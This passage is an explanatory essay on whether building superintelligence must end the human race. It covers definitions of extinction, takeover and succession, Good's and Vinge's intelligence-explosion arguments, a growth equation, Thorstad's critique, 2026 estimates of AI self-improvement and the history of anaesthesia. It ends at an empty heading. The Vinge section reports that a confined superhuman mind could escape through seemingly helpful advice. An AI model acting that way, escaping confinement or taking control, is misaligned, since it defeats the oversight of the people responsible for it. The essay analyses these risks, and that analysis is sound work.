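# Must superintelligence end the human race? The argument, and the comparison with earlier technological change

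## What the question means

Superintelligence is a system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of intellectual work. Many leading AI companies aim to build one in the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures that calls for a prohibition on the attempt. People who first meet the idea usually ask whether building such a machine must end the human race, and why it should go differently from the many alarming inventions humanity has survived, such as anaesthesia and electricity. Neither question has a yes-or-no answer as it stands, because "end" can mean at least four things, "must" is only the strongest of several claims people make, and the appeal to earlier inventions is an argument from analogy, which works only under some conditions.

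The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative scientific work. Bostrom left open what form it takes (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do badly at much that a single brain finds easy, such as holding a real-time conversation. If they counted, superintelligence would already have existed for centuries without ending the human race.

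Later wordings differ slightly, but the differences matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) refers to AI vastly better than humans at "nearly all cognitive tasks". The petition uses "essentially all", while the accompanying announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses only "most". A machine could beat everyone at most cognitive tasks and still be hopeless at the few required to take over a country. The phrase "all humans" is also ambiguous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, reports that some people expect a superintelligence to outdo humanity's combined intelligence, which is much more than outdoing each person separately.

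These definitions do not specify what the system would try to do. That depends on its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good result, since a perfectly aligned system used by a tyrant would do what the tyrant intends.

### What would end

Human extinction means that all human beings die and none come after them. A plague that killed 95% of the world's population would not count, according to Bostrom (2009), *The Future of Humanity*, because the survivors could start again. A useful argument about extinction also has to specify a date or a cause, since unless the species lasts forever it will cease to exist at some point, as an estimated 99.9% of all species already have. The question here is whether building superintelligence would cause human extinction.

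A different outcome, usually called takeover, is that AI systems take control of the world against the will of humans, who go on living in it. Writers on the subject often group takeover with extinction. Amadori and colleagues call one of their three camps the "extinction doctrine", but concede that strictly speaking it includes futures in which the species survives, with its civilisation in ruins or under permanent subjugation. They defend the label on the grounds that this camp most often predicts extinction, and that the other outcomes are about as bad and as irreversible. The label may be fair for sorting people into camps, but it causes some confusion when readers weigh evidence, because a reason to expect AI to escape control is not yet a reason to expect it to kill everybody. Amadori and colleagues cite seven quotations to support their statement that loss of control leads to the extinction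 of the species, but three of these mention lost control or danger to humanity and not extinction.

Humans might also lose their importance without any seizure of power. Organisations could hand over one decision after another as they find that AI systems decide faster and more cheaply than people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Amadori and colleagues quote, describes how this could leave people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In a milder version, humans stop working but remain owners and consumers. The term displacement covers both takeover and handover, and means that humans stop deciding what happens to the world or stop doing the work it depends on, whether or not they survive. These two losses should be distinguished, since a retired landowner does no work but may still decide a great deal.

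Finally, people might change into something else. Bostrom points out that a species can become extinct by dying out or by turning into one or more new life forms too different to count as the old one. A posthuman is a being that is descended from humans or built on them and has abilities far beyond any present human's. One example would be a copy of a person's mind running on a computer and thinking thousands of times faster than a brain. (Bostrom uses "posthuman condition" more loosely, and it can describe a level of technology reached by people with unaltered bodies.) Succession occurs when beings regarded as humanity's descendants or heirs, biological or artificial, displace humans. It can happen without anyone dying early. Whether it would end the human race or continue it depends partly on what one values in the human race, and no forecast can settle that. The novelist and mathematician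 Vernor Vinge predicted the end of "the human era", a phrase that fits all four outcomes.

Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that either annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. Permanent subjugation of humanity would meet this definition without extinction. If humanity died out and flourishing machines took its place, that would arguably not be an existential disaster, since the machines would be intelligent and come from Earth. An estimate of the probability of existential disaster from AI is therefore not an estimate of the probability of human extinction, though readers often take it for one.

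The outcomes could also occur years apart. David Dalrymple, a researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty.

### Inevitable, default, possible

The claims also vary in strength. The claim that superintelligence must end the human race means that this happens in every course of events in which people build it. One coherent path to survival, even an unlikely one, refutes this. A path is coherent if it is free of contradiction, consistent with physics, and made of steps that people could actually take from where they are.

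The default outcome is what would happen if no one took special and successful measures to prevent it. A houseplant dies by default. A healthy houseplant shows that houseplants don't have to die, but not that they survive by default, because somebody has been watering it. Similarly, extinction could be the default even if an international ban or a breakthrough in alignment research could prevent it. Survival itself wouldn't refute the default claim if people had taken such measures along the way. To refute it, one has to show that ordinary development would be enough for humanity to survive, with companies wanting products that work, customers complaining and engineers fixing faults, but no one making a special effort.

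The word "special" is vague. AI companies already employ people to work on alignment, and the default includes the effects of that work if it counts as ordinary but excludes them if it counts as special, which presumably makes the default worse. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about what the default is, because they classify this work differently.

The weakest claim is that superintelligence could end the human race. Bostrom (2009) claims about this much in *Superintelligence*, a short essay, where he says that it is an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad, and that the upside is enormous and the downside includes existential risk. The claim is hard to refute, because a critic would have to rule out every path to that outcome, for instance by proving that nobody can build a superintelligence or that one could never get the means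 to do such harm. But it is also uninformative, because it is true whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion.

An inevitable outcome is also the default, and a default outcome is also possible, but the reverse does not hold. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that if people start a full-throttle process of AI improving AI, "losing control is highly likely and the default". Amadori and colleagues quote this sentence as evidence for the extinction doctrine, but the claim is only that loss of control is the default if people start that process, which they might decline to do. The Future of Life Institute's petition is also weaker than it may look. It asks for a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", a condition that would be pointless if disaster were inevitable. A signatory needs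 to believe only that disaster is the default, or that it is possible and the odds are intolerable.

Some people come close to saying that superintelligence must end the human race. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system rewrites itself, and that there would be no second try after a fatal mistake. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

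Suppose he is right about that. It still takes a further premise to get from "no guarantee" to "it will fail". Write *p₁* for the chance of disaster in the first year, *p₂* for the chance in the second year given survival through the first, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is then

(1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*).

If the yearly risk stays at 0.1%, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and roughly one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand, so disaster is almost certain eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%, even though survival is never guaranteed. The case for inevitability therefore depends on whether the risk keeps falling, and how fast. Bostrom suggests that it might keep falling, because a civilisation that had survived the creation of superintelligence would have superintelligent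 foresight to guide it, and one spread over several planets would be harder to destroy.

Koçak and colleagues give some reason to think the dispute is about more than the meanings of words. They took 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from the podcast, paired them across different speakers, and judged that in 82% of the pairs no single speaker could hold both. The disagreements came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. But people in this debate also apparently tend to assume definitions rather than state them. Across all the topics studied, speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because language models did the sorting, with two human coders checking the extracted arguments of thirty speakers, and the guests of one podcast are not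 a representative sample of expert opinion.

### How an earlier case bears on a new one

An argument from analogy starts with an old case and a new one that share certain features. The result of the old case is known, and the arguer predicts the same or a similar result in the new one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and logicians have found no rule that separates good arguments from bad ones by their form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) credits the philosopher Paul Bartha with two conditions that a good argument must meet. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the old case, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new one.

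A prediction based on a past case can fail in two ways. First, the feature the two cases share may not have caused the earlier result. A baker might expect this week's loaf to rise because she is using the same blue tin as last week, when it was the yeast that made last week's loaf rise. Second, the new case may contain everything that caused the earlier result, along with something new that prevents it. If the baker uses the same yeast and flour but mixes them with boiling water, the water will kill the yeast.

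Counting resemblances does not reveal either mistake. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes it somewhat plausible that simple life once existed on Mars, or exists there now. Mars is frozen today, so it resembles the lakes more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy better supports life on ancient Mars, even though ancient Mars resembles the lakes less.

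The AI researcher Yann LeCun, another of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues analysed, argues that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures and that AI will be no exception. Whether the comparison holds depends on why countermeasures arrived in the earlier cases. If they arrived because humans stayed in charge and were cleverer than the thing they were countering, a critic will say that superintelligence removes that cause. LeCun replies that people will have their own AI assistants, at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. An argument over an analogy is useful when, as here, one side names a difference that would block the result and the other gives a reason why it would not.

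Pessimists also argue by analogy, and the same conditions apply to them. Yampolskiy compares controlling AI to building a perpetual motion machine, which a law of physics makes impossible. His comparison is only as good as the case for an equally strict obstacle to controlling AI. A failed analogy also doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. If the history of anaesthesia turns out to be a poor guide to superintelligence, that removes a reason for optimism but doesn't give one for pessimism.

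People who reason from many past cases take some of their terms from elsewhere, mostly from psychology. A reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to a new one to predict it. An outside view is a forecast based on how those cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the causes at work in the new case itself. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes learning the difference while writing a school textbook with colleagues in the 1970s. Their private guesses of the time still needed clustered around two years. He then asked the curriculum expert in the group how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and the group's own book ended up taking eight.

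Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and recommends starting with the outside view, then adjusting for the particulars of the case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) found that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Sceptics make much the same criticism of people who say that superintelligence is unlike anything before it. *Inside/Outside View*, a page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, warns that people now use "outside view" for more than forecasts based on past statistics.

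The reference class is fairly obvious for a textbook, but not for superintelligence. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that the same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class one puts it in. Superintelligence looks survivable when classed with new technologies, but a good deal more dangerous when classed with encounters between a species and a more capable rival. Every class drawn from human history also has a limitation that the class of textbook teams did not. It cannot contain a case of human extinction, since nobody would have been left to record it.

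## 1863 to 1993: from machine evolution to the end of the human era

The comparison between machines and a rival species is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius", the pen name of Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. The letter appeared less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* and applied Darwin's ideas to levers, clocks and steamships. Butler thought that machines had become a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. He argued that people keep and improve the useful ones, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals, only much faster. He wrote that people were already building the creature that would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth".

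Butler expected humanity to survive, with man becoming to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man" and probably being better off for it. He reasoned that machines need people to feed them, mend them and above all make more of them, so they would suffer terribly if humanity died out. This argument holds only while machines depend on people, and Butler recognised that they might eventually reproduce without help, because people have an interest in bringing that about. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

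Butler reworked the letter into a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The mathematician Alan Turing had that book in mind when he discussed the subject on a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". This forecast of displacement leaves open what would happen to people afterwards.

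The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, proposed a mechanism by which machines would pull so far ahead, which neither Butler nor Turing had explained in any detail. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science to machines and no longer need to work. The result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the extinction warning to a magazine piece that Vernor Vinge published in 1983, 24 years after Good's report.

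The better-known version appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

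Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often drop the condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, which says that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Both omissions change the meaning, because Good was recommending the machine as a means of survival and saying what would have to be true for it to work. The condition is awkward, though, because people would be relying on the machine's advice about control before they had it under control. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

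### Vinge's comparison

Vinge took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised, he wrote, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could happen through AI, through large computer networks that "wake up" along with their users, through very close links between people and computers, or through biological improvement of the brain. He called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working.

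Vinge compared the creation of superhuman intelligence with the rise of humankind because he thought each was a large jump in the speed of solving problems. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, in which variations are tried in the real world and the failures die. Humans can imagine what would happen if they did something and reject bad ideas before acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would run such simulations much faster still. A new engine, by contrast, gives people something else to think with or about, but they still do the thinking. Vinge wrote that Good's machine would no more be a tool of humanity than people are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

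This analogy is better than most because it includes the cause of the earlier result and a reason to expect the same cause in the new case. It is still an argument from a single case, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer. The economist Robin Hanson later tried to widen the sample with farming and industry. The new case also differs in a way that could block the result, since chimpanzees did not design humans, choose their motives or decide when to let them loose. Vinge wrote that people, as the initiators, have some freedom to set the starting conditions, but he compared it to the freedom of someone who sets off an avalanche and may not know which nudge is the right one.

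In Vinge's account, the "human era" ends when humans stop being the intelligence that drives progress. He also expected minds that could share thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that could copy parts of themselves or merge with others. The idea of a person as a separate and lasting self would then no longer fit the most important beings. He found this, and several of the other outcomes he described, more troubling than humanity's "passing from center stage".

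Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the scariest possible outcome. He asked readers to consider how humans treat animals. A world run by superhuman minds might still use minds of roughly human ability as components in larger systems. Some might only process signals, while others might be very like people except for a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". These could be the closest thing left to humans. At the other extreme, humans would become their own successors. They could live indefinitely, and those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters.

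The human era ends even in that best case, which is the clearest sign that Vinge meant something broader than extinction. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape than a person. It would have to grow, and it might eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it used to be. So "the human era will end" would be true if everybody died, survived as pets, or slowly became something greater than human. People who cite Vinge as predicting extinction are citing only one of the outcomes he described.

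Vinge's claim of inevitability was also conditional. He thought the Singularity would happen if it was possible, but that it might not be. The brain might have up to ten billion times the computing power of 1992 machines, or the philosophical critics of machine thought might be right. In either case, hardware progress would level off and people would enjoy a golden age with no further progress. If the Singularity was possible, he argued, automation would bring such a military and economic advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He did not expect confinement to work either, since a mind thinking a million times faster than its captors would eventually come up with helpful advice that also allowed it to escape. Built-in rules would make a machine weaker, so competition would favour machines without them. These arguments concern the arrival of superhuman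 intelligence and do not settle which of the outcomes follows.

This is partly why Vinge wanted more attention for what he called intelligence amplification, using computers and networks to raise human abilities instead of building a separate mind. He thought this would be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and researchers could improve a working mind without first working out what a mind is. It was already happening, mostly unnoticed. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Most importantly, he thought amplification would let people take part in the change.

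He had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was the safer route, but admitted that he could not. Amplifying a few individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. He concluded only that amplification might give people more options, and he did not suggest cutting funding for AI research.

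### The explosion as an equation

Good and Vinge both went from machines that design better machines to progress that runs away. The step needs an assumption about returns, which a short equation makes visible:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* · *I*ʳ

*I* is the capability of the best AI system, and d*I*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* is the returns to capability, or how much greater capability speeds up further improvement. If *r* is zero, AI does not help improve AI. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, and if *r* is above 1, it more than doubles it.

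If capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, its initial growth rate is 50% a year whatever *r* is. Capability after *t* years is (1 + *t*/4)² for *r* = 0.5, *e* to the power *t*/2 for *r* = 1, and 1/(1 − *t*/4)² for *r* = 1.5.

| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
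| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

The last column behaves this way because each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes fourteen months, the second ten and the third seven, so infinitely many fit into four years. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes about seventeen months. With *r* = 0.5, the doublings get longer, with the first taking twenty months and the second twenty-eight.

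"Each gain makes the next one faster" can therefore mean that capability grows by a larger amount each year, or that it grows by a larger percentage. With *r* = 0.5, the amount added per year doubles over the four years, while the percentage growth rate falls by half. The percentage rate keeps climbing only if *r* is above 1, which is what people usually mean by an explosion. The cases are also hard to tell apart early on, because after one year the fastest is only 14% ahead of the slowest, well within the error of any current measure of AI capability.

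No real system could follow the last column to its end. Once capability had grown by a factor of about 1.4 quadrillion, the next doubling would have to take one second, and no machine can design, build and test its successor in that time. The equation leaves out energy, chip factories and experiments that can't be sped up. These limits may hardly matter at first, but they come to dominate as everything else speeds up, so *r* falls. World population was growing in roughly this way in 1960, when a well-known model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around eleven billion by 2100.

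This alone offers little comfort. The curve has to bend somewhere, but the equation does not determine whether it bends when machines are twice as capable as they were at the start or a thousand times as capable.

### Whether the returns hold up

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He argues that there is little reason to expect such growth to last long enough to matter. He doesn't say the claim is impossible, but he considers it extraordinary and says its defenders have not produced the evidence it needs.

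Much of Thorstad's case concerns ideas getting harder to find. Researchers find the easy ideas first, much as someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines does not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the ideas that are left to find rather than from the researchers.

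Discoveries do get harder to make as the easy ones are used up, but a better AI system can help find the next improvement, whereas a new drug doesn't make pharmacologists any cleverer. The value of *r* depends on both effects. Progress can speed up for a time, even as discoveries get harder, if each one improves the search enough. Thorstad's historical cases show that returns are poor when the search itself doesn't improve, but they are weaker evidence on whether AI would improve it fast enough to compensate.

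His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a process has ten equal parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster, because the tenth part takes as long as before. Mining, building factories and generating power are slow parts of AI development, and faster software does little to speed them up. Physical limits also matter, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and can't shrink much further.

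Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Whether gains look linear depends a good deal on the units, however. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and there is now at least one candidate, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time, and it has been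 doubling in well under a year. But hours of work are no more the natural unit of intelligence than chess ratings are, so although the measure meets Thorstad's challenge, it does not settle the dispute.

I think Thorstad's replies to two defenders of the intelligence explosion are the most damaging part of his case, because they directly concern the value of *r*. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing, who was not so much cleverer than an average person, designed a computer, whereas the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being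 able to design a computer.

In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom assumed that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Once the system does most of the design work, this amounts to *r* = 2, and capability doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month eighteen, and then becomes infinite at month eighteen. He justified the assumption by supposing that machines had been doubling in capability every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with the history of chips. But the effort had risen eighteenfold, so the history suggests that improvements were getting harder to find.

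If Thorstad is right, superintelligence could still arrive. With *r* = 1 in the equation above, capability grows by a factor of about 148 in ten years without an explosion. But the argument for disaster changes, because slower growth gives people time to notice what is happening and rival systems time to catch up. That makes it harder to argue that a single system will end up in charge of everything. Thorstad accepts that some newer arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an explosion, but says they need more support for the claim that AI systems would be able to destroy humanity.

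### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a noticeable share of the work of AI research, so the strength of the feedback could partly be measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the feedback into links. Better algorithms directly make further discoveries easier or harder to find, the effect illustrated by Thorstad's pond. They also make AI systems more capable, which helps those systems find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The total effect is the product of the elasticities along the AI route plus the direct effect. If this total, which plays the same role as *r*, is above 1, progress accelerates even with no extra people or computers, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out.

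A fairly modest change in one link can move the system from one regime to the other, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.4% and raises AI capability by 0.5%. If each 1% of capability adds 1% to the pace of discovery, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, and progress fizzles. If AI becomes somewhat more useful in research, so that each 1% of capability adds 1.4%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1, and progress no longer fizzles.

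Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a figure of around 9% since coding agents came into use. They call the comparison a back-of-the-envelope calculation with vast uncertainty in both the data and the model. They think the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

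So the best available estimate puts AI development below the explosive range in September 2026. AI systems have improved fast, but the inputs have also grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Crediting all the recent progress to AI improving itself would repeat the mistake that Thorstad found in Bostrom's use of the history of chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, which has a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and this need not happen at any particular level of capability. A rising time horizon is therefore weak evidence for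 or against feedback.

Even a total above 1 might not last. If training a model needs two kinds of algorithm and AI can improve only one of them, progress speeds up only until the other becomes the bottleneck. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve, since a process that is already 50% efficient can at most double its efficiency. Others have more room. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, which counts against Thorstad's suggestion that software may already be near its best. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. An explosion confined to narrow abilities would fall short of superintelligence, because it would produce machines that were extremely good at making AI training efficient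 but perhaps not much better at anything else.

Economic feedback could instead make acceleration easier. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. The calculation with the 15% threshold omits this loop, mainly for simplicity and because the loop should be slower.

Klainerman doubts that the process could sustain itself. He grants that AI systems now improve parts of their own machinery, and that AI has solved mathematical problems that generations of mathematicians could not. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the model it runs on. But people set the objectives in every case, and he thinks major advances in AI will need new concepts that optimising towards a fixed objective does not produce. A loss function is the score that a system tries to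 minimise in training, and he asks, "What is the loss function for discovering algebra?" He compares the problem with creating life in the laboratory, where seventy years of work have produced many of the components but no self-sustaining cell.

The comparison with life has a weakness, because chemists have to get the whole cell working before anything reproduces, whereas AI companies already have a working process for making better AI, run by people, and can hand it over to AI a piece at a time. An explosion could happen while people still do some of the work. Klainerman's argument is stronger as a claim about a bottleneck. If inventing new concepts takes up a tenth of AI research and only people can do it, then by the same arithmetic that Thorstad used, research can never go more than ten times faster than it would without AI. At that speed, a decade of research would still take only a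 year, for as long as chips and power allowed.

Nobody has measured whether that tenth exists. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what share of their technical advances AI systems produce, and how much computing they use to run AI models for their own research. They found no data on the second.

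## 1993 to 2004: anaesthesia and the limits of comparison with earlier inventions

Vinge compared superhuman machines with the rise of a more capable species. People who expect a better result usually compare the machines with inventions that once frightened people and no longer do. Anaesthesia is one of the most favourable examples for their case. It ended the pain of surgery, which leading surgeons had thought unavoidable. Doctors and clergymen objected to it, and it killed some of its first patients, but a few generations later hardly anyone remembered the dispute.

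### Surgery before and after ether

Before 1846, surgeons in Europe and America generally operated on patients who were awake. Assistants held them or strapped them down, and some operating rooms had hooks and pulleys in the walls for this purpose. Doctors had tried opium, alcohol, hypnosis, bleeding and a hammer blow to a helmeted head, but none worked reliably. In 1839 the French surgeon Alfred Velpeau called escape from pain in surgery "a chimera". These details come from BLTC Research's *Utopian Surgery* (2004), an essay by the philosopher David Pearce. Pearce campaigns for the abolition of all suffering, so he has a motive to make opponents of anaesthesia look foolish, though he says where they were right.

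The chemistry had been available for decades. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that surgeons might use nitrous oxide, but people mostly inhaled it for fun at stage shows. Crawford Long, a doctor in rural Georgia, removed a cyst under ether in 1842 and published nothing about it until 1849. In January 1845 the dentist Horace Wells tried to demonstrate nitrous oxide to medical students in Boston. His patient got too little gas and cried out, and the students shouted "humbug". The next day Wells gave another patient too much and almost killed him.

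Wells's former colleague William Morton wanted to avoid a second fiasco, so he looked for something stronger. He tried ether on a goldfish, his spaniel, two assistants and himself, and then gave it to a merchant before pulling his tooth. On 16 October 1846, in the same amphitheatre where Wells had failed, Morton put a young printer named Gilbert Abbott under ether while a surgeon cut a tumour from beneath his jaw. The operation lasted about ten minutes. Abbott later said he had known it was going on but had felt no pain.

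The news crossed the Atlantic by steamship, and a London surgeon amputated a leg under ether before the end of the year. James Young Simpson, professor of obstetrics in Edinburgh, took up ether within weeks of hearing about it, but found it smelly, slow and irritating to the lungs. In November 1847 he announced that chloroform worked better, so surgeons had gained their first two dependable anaesthetics in thirteen months.

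### The objections and the deaths

Many of the objections were moral or religious. Some Scottish Calvinists quoted the verse in Genesis that condemns women to bear children in sorrow, and Simpson answered by citing the verse in which God puts Adam to sleep before taking his rib. Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics in Philadelphia, thought labour pains were a healthy sign of the "life force". A Presbyterian newspaper in the same city warned everyone who valued free agency to "beware of the slavery of etherization".

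This opposition is easy to exaggerate. Pearce himself says that religious resistance in mid-Victorian Britain was less widespread and less organised than some historians later suggested. His source for the claim that the city of Zurich outlawed anaesthesia is an 1865 item in an American magazine.

The objections about safety have held up much better. Meigs also pointed out that nobody knew how ether affected the brain or what its long-term effects were. Other critics feared that anaesthetics only paralysed patients and wiped their memories, leaving them in agony that they could not express. That seems to be false of ether and chloroform, but almost a century later some surgeons mistook curare, an arrow poison that relaxes the muscles, for an anaesthetic and operated on people who were paralysed and fully awake. During the operation, a patient in agony looked just like one who felt nothing.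 But the patients remembered what had happened, and surgeons have not made the same mistake with people since.

The first known death under anaesthesia was in January 1848, about two months after Simpson's announcement, when fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died under chloroform while a doctor was removing her toenail. Chloroform can disturb the rhythm of the heart, and a dangerous dose is not much larger than the dose that makes a patient unconscious. Edinburgh doctors gave it on a folded handkerchief, with no set dose, until the patient stopped responding. Simpson had thought chloroform absolutely safe and blamed the early deaths on incompetent English doctors.

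An intelligent man could believe this because deaths from either drug were rare. According to Pearce, chloroform directly killed about 1 in 2,500 of the people who received it in Victorian Britain, and ether about 1 in 15,000. A doctor who gave chloroform to 500 patients therefore had an 82% chance of never losing one to it. He would not have learned from his own cases that ether was safer. Seeing the difference required combining the cases of many doctors. In 15,000 uses of each drug, chloroform would kill about six patients and ether about one.

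John Snow, the doctor better known for tracing cholera to a London water pump, treated the danger as a problem of dosage. He published a book on ether in 1847, introduced inhalers that delivered a measured amount, and watched each patient closely. When he gave Queen Victoria chloroform during a birth in 1853, he used enough to dull the pain without making her unconscious. In 1862 Joseph Clover introduced an apparatus that supplied chloroform in controlled concentrations. Breathing tubes, ventilators, heart monitors and long specialist training came later.

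Pearce puts the present British death rate from anaesthesia at about 1 in 250,000. That is a hundredth of the Victorian rate for chloroform and about a seventeenth of the rate for ether, so Victorians could already cut the risk about sixfold by choosing ether over chloroform. He gives no source for these rates, and the Victorians may have counted deaths differently, so the direction and rough size of the fall are more reliable than the exact ratio.

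### What the history can support

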